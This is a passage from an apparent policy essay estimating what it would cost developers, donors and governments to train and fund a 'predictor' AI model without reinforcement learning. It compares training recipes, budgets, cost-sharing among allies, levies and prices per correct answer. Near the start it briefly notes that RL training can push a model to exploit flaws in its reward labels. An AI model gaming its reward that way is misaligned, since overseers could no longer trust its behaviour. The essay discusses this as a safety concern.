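Extra pretraining keeps the model within the strict definition. In GPT-4.5, it closed about 40% of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. If closing the whole gap takes ten times the pretraining compute, as Epoch AI estimated, a $20 million run would cost $200 million. Splitting the tenfold increase evenly between parameters and training tokens would also make the model 3.2 times larger, so each token it generates would cost 3.2 times as much.

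A cheaper idea is to label the training data by quality. Dearnaley's earlier essay *How to Control an LLM's Behavior* describes a way to do this called conditional training. The developer marks passages in the pretraining data as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the marks along with the text. When someone uses the model, the software sets the probability of the "bad" mark to zero, so the model produces only the kind of text that followed "good".

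Dearnaley proposes this as a safer route to alignment than RL. If 1% of the training examples show bad behaviour, a capable model should behave badly about 1% of the time, and nothing in training pushes it to seek out flaws in the labels. In forum debate, supporters have extended the idea from alignment to skills. They would take whatever rater an RL stage would have used, convert its scores into "good" or "bad" labels for a huge collection of attempts, pretrain a model on the labelled attempts, and then ask it for "good" ones.

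The mathematics partly supports this. When RL includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, Talwar and colleagues give its ideal result as

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, and $\beta$ is very small, the bad answers disappear and the good ones keep their relative probabilities. That is exactly the base model conditioned on "good".

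Conditioning on success and RL give different results when success depends partly on luck. Suppose 90% of the entrepreneurs in the training data follow a strategy that works half the time, and the other 10% follow one that works 90% of the time. The better strategy accounts for 0.09 of the 0.54 successes, so a model conditioned on success will choose it only 17% of the time. RL would push the model toward choosing it nearly always. A developer could get a similar result by repeatedly letting the model act, labelling the results and retraining. After eight rounds, the model would choose the better strategy 92% of the time. But this is a form of RL, because each round trains the model on the consequences of its own actions.

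Critics object more broadly that some skills can only come from trial and error. A newly invented variant of Go has no expert games to label, yet a program can become very strong at it by playing against itself. Founding a company on an original plan, a less clear-cut example, takes thousands of judgements that no founder writes down, and the plan is valuable partly because nobody has tried it. Labels can replace RL only where people or other models have already done the trial and error and recorded it. That may be enough for much forecasting and research advice, but probably not for an agent that has to outperform everyone in its training data.

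There is also little evidence about reasoning. Dearnaley cites two studies in which labelled pretraining beat fine-tuning, but those studies measured models' behaviour rather than their ability to solve hard problems. The labels are affordable. Running 33 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's V4-Flash would cost $4.6 million at its launch price, about a quarter of the cost of V4-Pro's pretraining run, and a small classifier would cost much less. Dearnaley admits that correcting the labels later would be slow and expensive, because the developer has to pretrain again, and suggests testing them through fine-tuning first.

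A model trained this way still counts as a predictor if the labels describe text that others wrote. Conditioning it on "good" will make it overestimate how often plans succeed if the labels reflect how things turned out, so anyone using it to forecast should leave the label out.

The training costs in the table are for a model the size of V4-Pro. The costs of use are relative to the cost of one ordinary answer from the base model.

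| Method | Capability recovered | Added training cost | Compute per answer | Departure from the strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 attempts with a checker | Large if the checker is sound and the task is within reach | None | 22 times | None |
| Vote among 16 attempts | All of the gap on MATH500 in the best case | None | 16 times | None |
| Power sampling | 18–87% of the gap on MATH500, none consistently on AIME | None | 9 times for short answers, up to 85 for long ones | Model unchanged, but answers lose calibration |
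| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning | Most of the gap in competition maths, less in software | About $40,000 with machine-written solutions, $10 million with human ones | 2–30 times | Small with human solutions, large with those of RL-trained models |
| Distillation from RL-trained teachers | Nearly all | About $0.3 million, plus the teachers | 2–30 times | Very large |
| Ten times the pretraining | Between 40% and all of the gap on general measures | $180 million | About 3 times | None |
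| Pretraining with quality labels | Unmeasured for reasoning | Up to $5 million | Unchanged | Small if the labels describe other people's text |

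## Could philanthropy or taxpayers carry the cost?

Donors and governments can afford a predictor-only model that stays one to two years behind the frontier, and governments have already paid for base models only a little weaker. Matching the largest closed training run every year would cost more than any donor now gives away and more than most governments would spend. The OpenAI Foundation has enough wealth on paper to do it for a year or two. For everyone else, the cost also multiplies each year, while grants and public budgets mostly stay level.

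### Why buyers would pay too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the provider can't exclude people who haven't paid. The safety benefit of a predictor fits this description fairly well. If the predictor detects a dangerous plan by a commercial AI agent, people who paid nothing are as safe as those who paid.

Suppose 500 banks, insurers and ministries would each gain $2 million a year from that extra safety, and the predictor costs $400 million a year. (All three numbers are invented.) If $v_i$ is the value to organisation $i$ and $c$ is the cost, then

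$$\sum_i v_i = \$1\ \text{billion} > c, \qquad \text{but } v_i < c \text{ for every } i.$$

The project is worth doing, but no single organisation would pay for it, and each would prefer that the others did.

A project could still sell part of what a predictor produces, because it can withhold forecasts from people who don't pay. Investors evidently expect some demand. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reports that Sooth Labs, a startup that forecasts geopolitical and market events for businesses, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. That investment is a bet on future sales, and $50 million would cover the smallest of the three annual budgets for only five to nine weeks.

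Selling forecasts would also put pressure on the project to stop being predictor-only. Customers want accuracy, and RL with a suitable reward has improved forecasts in several recent experiments. A company that lost customers to an RL-trained rival would have a strong reason to add an RL stage. Charging safety researchers for access would avoid this problem but raise little new money, since most of them would pay out of grants from the same donors and governments.

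The public-good argument also justifies paying only for what the predictor offers beyond the base models people can already download. A donor who spent $20 million on another model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would get something close to what DeepSeek and Nvidia give away. To add something, the money would have to buy a cleaner training set, newer knowledge or a stronger model.

### What donors could pay for

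LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, is the closest thing to an existing predictor project. It began with $30 million and 15 staff, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he says he plans to prove the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to fund training at frontier scale, which the initial $30 million was never meant to pay for.

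Governments were the first to respond on a large scale. In September 2026 LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). That is about US$220 million at an assumed 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar. LawZero didn't say how many years the money has to last.

The flat budget, with $100 million a year for the final run, comes to $300 million to $500 million a year once research compute and staff are included. LawZero's new US$220 million would cover five to nine months of that. A smaller programme could make one V4-Pro-sized run a year for $20 million, spend two to four times that on research compute in total, including the run, and employ 40 staff at $500,000 each. That would cost $60 million to $100 million a year, so the money would last between two and nearly four years. Its model would start more than a year and a half behind the frontier and fall about five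 months further behind each year. LawZero also has its own research to pay for, including turning ordinary text into the marked statements that Scientist AI needs, so only part of the money could go to training runs.

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of LawZero's backers and the largest long-standing funder of AI safety research. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single round for technical safety research. Its total spending on AI is larger, but a predictor on the flat budget would cost that much every four to seven weeks. Coefficient Giving could more easily pay for one V4-Pro-sized run, or for a year of research on a cheaper training recipe.

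Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, already trains open models and publishes their base versions. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded it $152 million over five years to build open models for science, with $75 million coming from the NSF. That is about $30 million a year, which is enough to pay for a V4-Pro-sized training run but not for the research and staff needed to support it.

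The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which covers model safety, protection of young users and preparation for biological threats. The pledge has no deadline, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

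The OpenAI Foundation's past grants are a poor guide to what it will do. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, including just under $2 million for an AI safety fund and alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave about $41 million in 2025. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

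The table compares these sums with the three annual budgets, including research compute and staff.

| Source of money | Hold spending flat | Follow a year behind | Match each frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 round, $40 million | 4–7 weeks | 1–7 weeks | 1–2 days |
| NSF and Nvidia grant to Ai2, $30 million a year | 3–5 weeks of each year | 1–5 weeks of the first year | 1–2 days of the first year |
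| Canada and Germany's money for LawZero, US$220 million | 5–9 months | 6 weeks to 9 months | 5–11 days |
| OpenAI Foundation at $1 billion a year | Indefinitely | 7 months to 3 years | 3–7 weeks of the first year |
| OpenAI Foundation's whole $25 billion pledge | 50–80 years | At least 3 years | 1–2 years |

The last two rows assume that the foundation would give everything to a predictor, which it clearly won't. A fifth to a half of its current giving would cover the flat budget, which is conceivable if the foundation came to see a predictor as a central part of AI resilience.

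The foundation would find it difficult to spend much more than that, because the $167 billion consists of OpenAI shares and rights to shares. It would have to sell shares in the company it controls, and their value depends on investors' confidence. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. If confidence fell, the foundation would lose much of its wealth, perhaps just as other funders were pulling back.

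The foundation could also ask OpenAI, which it controls, to keep one of its existing frontier base models available. That would cost a few million dollars a year, much less than a new training run.

### What public money has bought

Public bodies have mostly paid for models much smaller than V4-Pro. In the table, cost is an estimate of what renting chips for the final run would have cost at V4-Pro's efficiency. The distance from the frontier comes from the same calculation as for the open base models. The last two rows show what a public supercomputer could train if it did nothing else for three months, at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

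| Model or machine | Home of the project | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Years behind, by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Switzerland | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $13 million | 2.0 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Ai2, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million | 2.6 |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | Abu Dhabi | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | 2.3 |
| Isambard-AI, three months | Britain | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $26 million | 1.7 |
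| JUPITER, three months | Germany and the EU | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | $115 million | 1.2 |

**Apertus** is the best example of a government-backed base model. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing centre on about 15 trillion tokens, and released the weights, data recipe and code in September 2025. It used about two thirds as much compute as V4-Pro, but probably got less ability from it. Apertus is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter on every token, and mixture-of-experts models like V4-Pro usually learn more from the same compute.

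**K2-Horizon** comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the government of Abu Dhabi founded and finances, so the emirate very likely paid for it. The *K2-Horizon* report doesn't give a cost. By the usual formula, pretraining all six models took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $18 million of rented computing, but the largest model accounted for little more than a quarter of that. The team trained four smaller models on 22 trillion tokens each, for uses from home computers to company servers, which makes sense for a public institution with many kinds of users. A predictor project with the same money would put nearly all of it into one model, bringing that model's compute close to V4-Pro's.

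The American government has mainly paid for shared access to computing. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). That is about $430 million a year, roughly the same as the flat predictor budget. But NAIRR is meant to serve thousands of researchers, and the pilot that the NSF began in 2024 is far smaller than the task force recommended. The pilot divides computing time among hundreds of academic projects, so no single project gets enough for a large pretraining run.

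European supercomputers have the same limitation. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The German government shared the cost of JUPITER with EuroHPC, which pools money from the European Union and its members. If JUPITER's operators set aside all other work for three months, it could train a predictor about a year behind the largest closed runs. No other public machine in the table comes as close. But climate scientists and physicists would object, and the project would need the machine again every year.

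*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Britain's public AI computing grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of peak speed) in the year after January 2025. Most of it is in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 chips. Isambard-AI would need more than two months to train a model of V4-Pro's size, and a single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build an open national model.

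### From $8 million to $40 billion

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) contains the cheapest published plan for a national model. The model would be for Brazil or Mexico and on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Malagon and colleagues found that a government could pay for the H100 chips and electricity with $8 million if training took 150 days, or $14 million if it took 90 days, because a shorter schedule needs more chips. Using older A100 chips would cost $19 million to $32 million. All these plans fall under a ceiling of $52 million, which they took from the first-year spending on a Mexican internet programme.

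The low figure depends on an optimistic assumption about efficiency. Malagon and colleagues assume that an H100 reaches 55% of its FP8 peak, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. DeepSeek got about a quarter of that when it trained V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency, the government would need about four times as many chips, which would cost $33 million to $56 million, and the 90-day plan would exceed the ceiling. Renting chips for a single model would be much cheaper, at around $6 million, but the government would own no chips afterwards. None of these figures includes staff, data or experiments.

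Such a model would be just over two years behind the frontier, measured by compute. Malagon and colleagues don't claim it would be closer, and they want a model good enough for schools, courts and public offices in local languages. But a two-year lag would be a serious handicap for a model used to make forecasts or check frontier agents.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre nearly $40 billion. They conclude that no state except the United States and China is credibly on course to build frontier models independently. The European Union hopes to seed four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each. If one of them used H100s at the utilisation and precision assumed for JUPITER, in three months it could do a little under a fifth of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP assumed for the largest training run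 of 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has 550,000 chips newer than the H100.

A few states have the money. Matching the frontier for three years would cost $60 billion to $250 billion, and the United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. But most national AI spending goes to data centres that will serve many customers, and a government would still have to be persuaded to give up months of a data centre's capacity for a predictor.

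Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states not to attempt frontier training. They recommend storing the weights of good open models and building enough computing to run them, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that wants a predictor could similarly store the best open base models each year. This is the strongest argument against publicly funding a training run, but it holds only as long as companies keep releasing base models, and Moonshot apparently stopped after Kimi K2.

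### Chips, salaries and annual budgets

A funder with enough money may still be unable to get chips. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that developers use for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and most national programmes depend on American hardware. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before offering two of its models to any foreigner, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it couldn't quickly determine its users' nationalities. A government with its own copy of a predictor's weights wouldn't lose access to the finished model this way, but it would still need new chips, or permission to rent them, for each refresh.

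To deal with the shortage, LawZero has accepted a donation of computing from Nvidia and is setting up dedicated machines in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C. If it spent half its new money on chips at $50,000 per H100, the all-in price implied by Amazon's Indiana data centre, it would get about 2,200. At 30% utilisation, they could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, twice the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro. That would be enough for a respectable predictor project if the chips were used for nothing else, but LawZero also needs them for experiments.

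Individual grants from ordinary public subsidies are too small to fund a training run. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund has C$300 million, the same amount as LawZero's award, but it gives each applicant at most C$5 million over up to three years and accepts only for-profit companies, according to Bennett Jones' *Canada’s AI Efforts in 2025*. The largest grant would pay for less than a fifth of a V4-Pro-sized run.

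Salaries are harder to assess. LawAI (2026) cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a package worth €190 million. The American, British and European public bodies that oversee AI each have smaller annual budgets, and the offer is about as large as the total that Canada and Germany promised LawZero. It is an extreme case, and some very good researchers accept much lower pay to work on safety. A follower also needs people who can apply known methods reliably more than it needs the few who invent new ones. But the budgets assume 200 staff at $500,000 each, which is already generous by public-sector standards, and a ministry might refuse to pay it.

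Annual budgets are the most serious obstacle to anything beyond flat spending. Governments usually raise a programme's budget by a few per cent a year, or fix it for several years in advance. The cost of the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. If a grant pays a share $s_0$ of a frontier run in its first year and then stays level, its share after $t$ years is

$$s_t = \frac{s_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

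where $g$ is the growth factor. In the fifth year of Ai2's grant, $t$ is 4, so $30 million will buy between 1/33 and 1/150 of the share of a frontier run that it bought in the first year.

Government funding decisions also take time. In February 2026, the Canadian government announced a signed letter of intent to back LawZero, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The commitment came seven months later, which is quick for two governments, but at Epoch AI's growth rate, the frontier's effective compute grew almost fivefold in that time. Britain plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030, when a frontier run could cost 33 to 150 times as much as in 2026.

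A project that stays a year behind the frontier would need its full budget to rise from $0.3–1.8 billion in 2026 to $1.7–14 billion in 2028. Few legislatures would commit to that in advance for a model with no customers, and a donor would need a very large endowment. Flat spending fits how governments and foundations work much better. But sponsors would have to accept from the start that the model will fall further behind each year, unless cheaper recipes like Magic's become available.

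### When others add the RL stage

If a public project releases its weights, anyone can use RL to turn the model into an agent fairly quickly. The K2 Team used RL to train five specialist versions of its largest model, in areas such as search and tool use, then merged their weights in a few minutes. The longest sequence of RL runs took 4.7 days, and fine-tuning took another 8.6 days. The team also published its RL software. For a model of V4-Pro's size, an RL stage would cost perhaps $5 million to $20 million.

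This problem grows with the predictor's lead over other open base models. A public predictor no better than Nemotron or V4-Pro would give agent developers almost nothing new. If it were a year ahead of every other open base model, though, developers who could never have afforded the pretraining would get a much stronger starting point, and taxpayers who wanted a less goal-directed model would have helped to produce more capable goal-directed ones.

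A licence forbidding RL would be very hard to enforce against a developer who keeps the resulting model private. A better option is to offer the newest predictor only through a service that the project controls, and release the weights a year or so later. By then, the leading labs would be well ahead, so the model would be much less useful to someone building agents. Researchers would still get the weights eventually, and users could get current forecasts in the meantime.

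Holding back the weights conflicts with what public funders usually want. Swiss taxpayers paid for an open model that anyone can use. Ministers who pay for "sovereign" AI will probably want a copy they can run themselves, and every additional copy is another chance for someone to steal or misuse the weights. Holding back the weights also makes the model less of a public good, since outside researchers can't examine it closely.

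### Sharing the bill among allies

Several countries can split the cost of a predictor and each get the whole benefit, because one country's use doesn't reduce what is left for the others. Canada and Germany have begun to do this. Canada is giving LawZero C$150 million and Germany €100 million (a little over C$160 million), according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The commitment followed a joint declaration on AI and a new Sovereign Technology Alliance, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes as a way to strengthen cooperation among trusted partners. Canada's contribution to a British alignment research programme in July 2025 was much smaller, at $1 million.

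If ten countries shared the costs equally, the flat budget would cost each one $30 million to $50 million a year, less than half of what Canada alone has promised LawZero. Following a year behind would cost each country an average of $100 million to $670 million a year over three years, and matching the frontier would cost $2 billion to $8 billion. A rich country could easily afford the flat budget, and it could afford to follow a year behind, at least at the low end of the range. Matching the frontier would need the kind of commitment that governments normally reserve for defence.

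Pooling has a much smaller effect on how long a group can keep up. Doubling the number of paying members doubles the budget, but with costs growing by a factor of $g$ a year, this buys only

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

extra years, or about seven to nine months. Going from two members to twenty buys roughly two to two and a half years. An alliance that set out to match the frontier would run out of new members long before costs stopped rising.

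Some benefits of an alliance don't depend on its budget. A group of countries can bargain for chips more effectively than one can, and the project is less likely to collapse if one government changes its mind. Several countries with different interests might also trust a jointly run forecaster more than one owned by a single government or company. But members will argue over where to put the computers and whom to hire, and each has a reason to let the others pay. The simplest way to discourage members from leaving the bill to others is to limit access to the current model to countries that join, which is another argument for delaying the release of the weights.

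*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something much larger, a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out frontier training runs together. It would begin with a pilot, expand if that went well, and eventually absorb competing projects. American membership would largely solve the problem of getting chips, and access to them would be the main incentive for other countries to join. Belfield doesn't have a predictor in mind, but any such partnership would produce a frontier base model on the way to its finished systems and could keep a copy at little cost. Belfield also acknowledges that joint projects are harder to justify if better algorithms reduce the need for enormous training runs. Magic's fiftyfold saving would be such an improvement if other developers can reproduce it.

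US allies have built expensive alternatives to American technology before. Europe developed its Galileo satellite navigation system because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts at tens of billions of dollars, and they expect similar duplication in AI. The ministers who announced LawZero's funding talked about sovereignty and jobs as well as safety. Governments would probably provide more money for those reasons than for safety alone, but they would also want products that compete with American agents, and a predictor without RL is poorly suited to that.

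## What would developers and users end up paying?

Instead of funding a predictor itself, a government could require every large AI developer to keep one available. Developers would pay for it, but they might pass some of the cost on to customers or cut other research. If the rule only required developers to keep a base model they already have, the cost would be negligible. A separate clean training run would cost Anthropic and OpenAI about 2% to 6% of a year's revenue, and most of that would probably come out of profits and other research.

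### How a developer's bill becomes a user's price

Keeping a predictor costs about the same however many tokens the developer sells, which limits how much of the cost customers pay. If a company already charges the price that earns it the most, a new fixed cost gives it no reason to charge more, because a higher price would still drive away too many customers to be worthwhile. So shareholders bear most of the cost at first. Taxpayers bear some of it too if the company is profitable and can deduct the cost. At the US federal rate of 21%, taxpayers would bear $315 million of a $1.5 billion run.

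Some of the cost could still reach users later. If the rule drove a few developers out of the market, the rest would face less competition and could charge more. A shortage of chips could also raise prices. In April 2026 the industry wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of the year. At the company's third-quarter rate of spending, that is about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic did a $1.5 billion run entirely on those chips, it would have 14% fewer tokens to sell. If every developer did the same, prices would rise by about 7%, assuming a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 2%. That is close to a worst case, since a developer would more likely take the chips from research.

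A government could also charge developers a levy on each token and spend the money on one shared predictor. The cost would then rise with sales, and the amount that reached prices would depend on how many competitors paid. In a standard model named after the economist Augustin Cournot, $n$ developers sell the same product and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If $m$ of them pay a levy of $t$ per token, the price rises by

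$$\Delta P = \frac{m}{n+1}\,t$$

Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* suggests there may eventually be six or more frontier developers. With six, users pay 86% of the levy if it covers all of them, 43% if it covers three and 14% if it covers one. If a levy of 2.2% of the price covers three of the six, the price rises by 0.9%, those three lose the other 1.3% on every token, and their exempt rivals earn 0.9% more. Real models aren't identical, so a developer whose customers strongly prefer its model could pass on more.

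Fixed costs are also a bigger burden for smaller developers. A run on 200,000 H100s would have used 11% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, 17% of Anthropic's and 33% of SpaceXAI's, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Among Chinese developers, a $1.5 billion run would cost about seven times the annual research compute spending that Denain and Wu report for Z.ai, and about eleven times that for MiniMax. A rule that required the same run from everyone would therefore protect the biggest companies from competition. Requiring each developer to match its own largest pretraining run, and exempting developers below a certain size, would be fairer.

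### Keeping a base model or training a clean one

Keeping and serving an existing base model costs a lab about $5 million a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the cost would be 0.007% of its annual revenue. It would be 0.02% to 0.04% of its research compute spending. Even if customers paid for all of it, a price of $40 per million tokens would rise by less than a cent.

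A separate clean run costs much more. The table assumes $1.5 billion, the cost of a frontier run in 2026. This excludes experiments, most of which a leading lab has already done.

| Developer and period | Research compute, annual rate | Clean run as share of research compute | Clean run as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $12 billion | 13% | 4.6% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $26 billion | 6% | 2.2% |
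| OpenAI, 2026 | about $25 billion | 6% | 6% |

Anthropic's third-quarter row is based on the total compute bill of close to $40 billion a year given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and on the assumption that research still gets two thirds of it. The OpenAI row uses OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending and the roughly even split between research and serving that Epoch AI found for 2025. OpenAI's revenue figure, $2 billion a month, comes from SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* and dates from the spring, so the true share is probably lower by now.

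These percentages could change quickly. Frontier runs get 2.4 to 3.5 times more expensive each year, while total compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so a run's share of research compute should stay about the same or fall. Revenue is less predictable. If Anthropic's revenue only doubled each year, a clean run would take 3% to 7% of it in 2028.

A run costing 2% of revenue can still take a large part of a thin profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Spread evenly over the year, the clean run would have cut the second-quarter profit to about $600 million and raised the third-quarter loss to about $940 million. But the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the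 books* (2026), so it could afford the run.

Google could absorb the cost most easily. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $128 billion in the third quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). A clean run would cost 0.3% of that revenue, annualized, and Alphabet could pay for it out of advertising without raising its AI prices.

A lab could also spend less than $1.5 billion, because the shortage of human-written text would probably force a strict predictor to be smaller. If the rule allowed synthetic text, the lab could use a checkpoint from before it added agent records instead of doing the clean run.

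### What else the chips could do

The price of the chips understates the cost if the lab could have earned more by using them for something else. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers and took in $16.29 billion. Subtracting $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partner fees leaves about $5.50 of revenue for each dollar of that compute. By that measure, using $1.5 billion of chips for a predictor would mean giving up about $8 billion.

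The true loss is probably much smaller, because $5.50 is an average and additional customers may be willing to pay less. If another dollar spent on serving earned $5.50, Anthropic would have a strong reason to move chips out of research. It keeps about two thirds of its compute budget in research, so it must either expect less from extra serving or value research very highly. Tom's Hardware reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded the company's available compute, which makes the second explanation at least plausible.

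If the lab can rent more chips, the price of replacements is a better ceiling on what the predictor costs it. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multiyear deals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). At an assumed premium of 50%, replacing $1.5 billion of chips would cost $2.25 billion. The $8 billion figure applies only if the lab can't rent chips at any reasonable price.

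A lab that takes the chips from research instead falls slightly behind. If research compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year and the predictor uses a share $s$ of it, the delay in years is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln g}$$

For Anthropic, with $g = 4$ and $s$ between 6% and 13%, the delay is 16 to 37 days. For OpenAI, with $g = 3$ and $s = 6\%$, it is 21 days. Both estimates assume that progress depends only on research compute and that the lab learns nothing useful from the clean run.

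A delay of a few weeks can matter when rivals release models so close together. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth had already slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, which Zvi Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. If a delay cut growth in one quarter from 45% to 40% (an invented effect), Anthropic would lose about $850 million of revenue. Over two such quarters, the lost revenue would exceed the chip cost of the predictor run.

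This is the strongest reason for a lab not to train a clean predictor voluntarily. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI, which would make research compute especially hard to give up. If a rule required all the leading labs to train clean predictors, they would fall behind by similar amounts and the competitive loss would mostly disappear. Developers not covered by the rule would still gain a few weeks on those labs.

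### How many tokens would cover the cost?

If users paid for the predictor directly, its developer would have to sell enough tokens to cover the model's fixed cost before the next refresh. At a margin of $1 per million tokens after serving costs, that would take 22 trillion tokens for a V4-Pro-sized model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of testing, and 1,500 trillion for a $1.5 billion model.

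These volumes are not enormous by the standards of the largest companies. In October 2025, OpenAI's service for developers processed 6 billion tokens a minute, and Google processed 1.3 quadrillion a month across all its products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*.

| Tokens the predictor must sell | OpenAI's developer service, October 2025 | All Google products, October 2025 |
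|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion | 2.5 days | 12 hours |
| 1,500 trillion | 174 days | 35 days |

Volumes have grown a lot since then, so both models would need an even smaller share of today's market. But The Decoder points out that Google's figure mostly reflects computing effort, not how much people use its products. That matters for a predictor because reasoning models generate huge numbers of tokens, while a forecaster may need only one word. Suppose each forecast uses 20,000 tokens of background documents and a very short answer. At a margin of two cents per forecast, the cheaper model would have to make 1.1 billion forecasts a year, and the expensive one 75 billion, or about nine for every person alive.

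Even $1 per million tokens is a high margin for some kinds of work. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, and developers charge much less for this repeated text, which is called cached input. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, attributes most of the cost of using coding agents to cached input. Suppose 97 of every 100 tokens are cached, two are new input and one is output. At the November list prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the average price is then 75 cents per million tokens, which is less than the $1 margin. A predictor's developer would have to make its money on new documents and answers, or charge in some other way.

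Subscriptions look much more realistic for the smaller model than for the $1.5 billion one. A thousand customers each paying $22,000 a year, on top of the cost of serving them, would cover the smaller model's cost. To fund the larger one, each of the roughly 11,900 Anthropic customers that brought in at least $100,000 over the past year would have to pay another $126,000.

### The price of a correct answer

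A predictor usually needs more attempts than an RL-trained model to solve a hard problem, so comparing prices per token is misleading. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a checker stops the process at the first success, the average cost of a correct answer is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

The next table shows the cost of solving a maths problem, using the average answer lengths that Zhang and colleagues measured: 3,248 tokens for the base model and 6,504 for the RL-trained model. It assumes that the base model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the RL-trained model on 90%, and that the checker is free and never makes mistakes. The output prices per million tokens are $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra (from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, and $3.48 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at launch.

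| Model and method | Output price per million tokens | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained, one attempt | $40 | $0.29 |
| RL-trained, one attempt | $10 | $0.07 |
| Predictor, one attempt after another | $40 | $1.30 |
| Predictor, 22 attempts at once | $40 | $3.17 |
| Predictor, one attempt after another | $3.48 | $0.11 |
| Predictor, 22 attempts at once | $3.48 | $0.28 |

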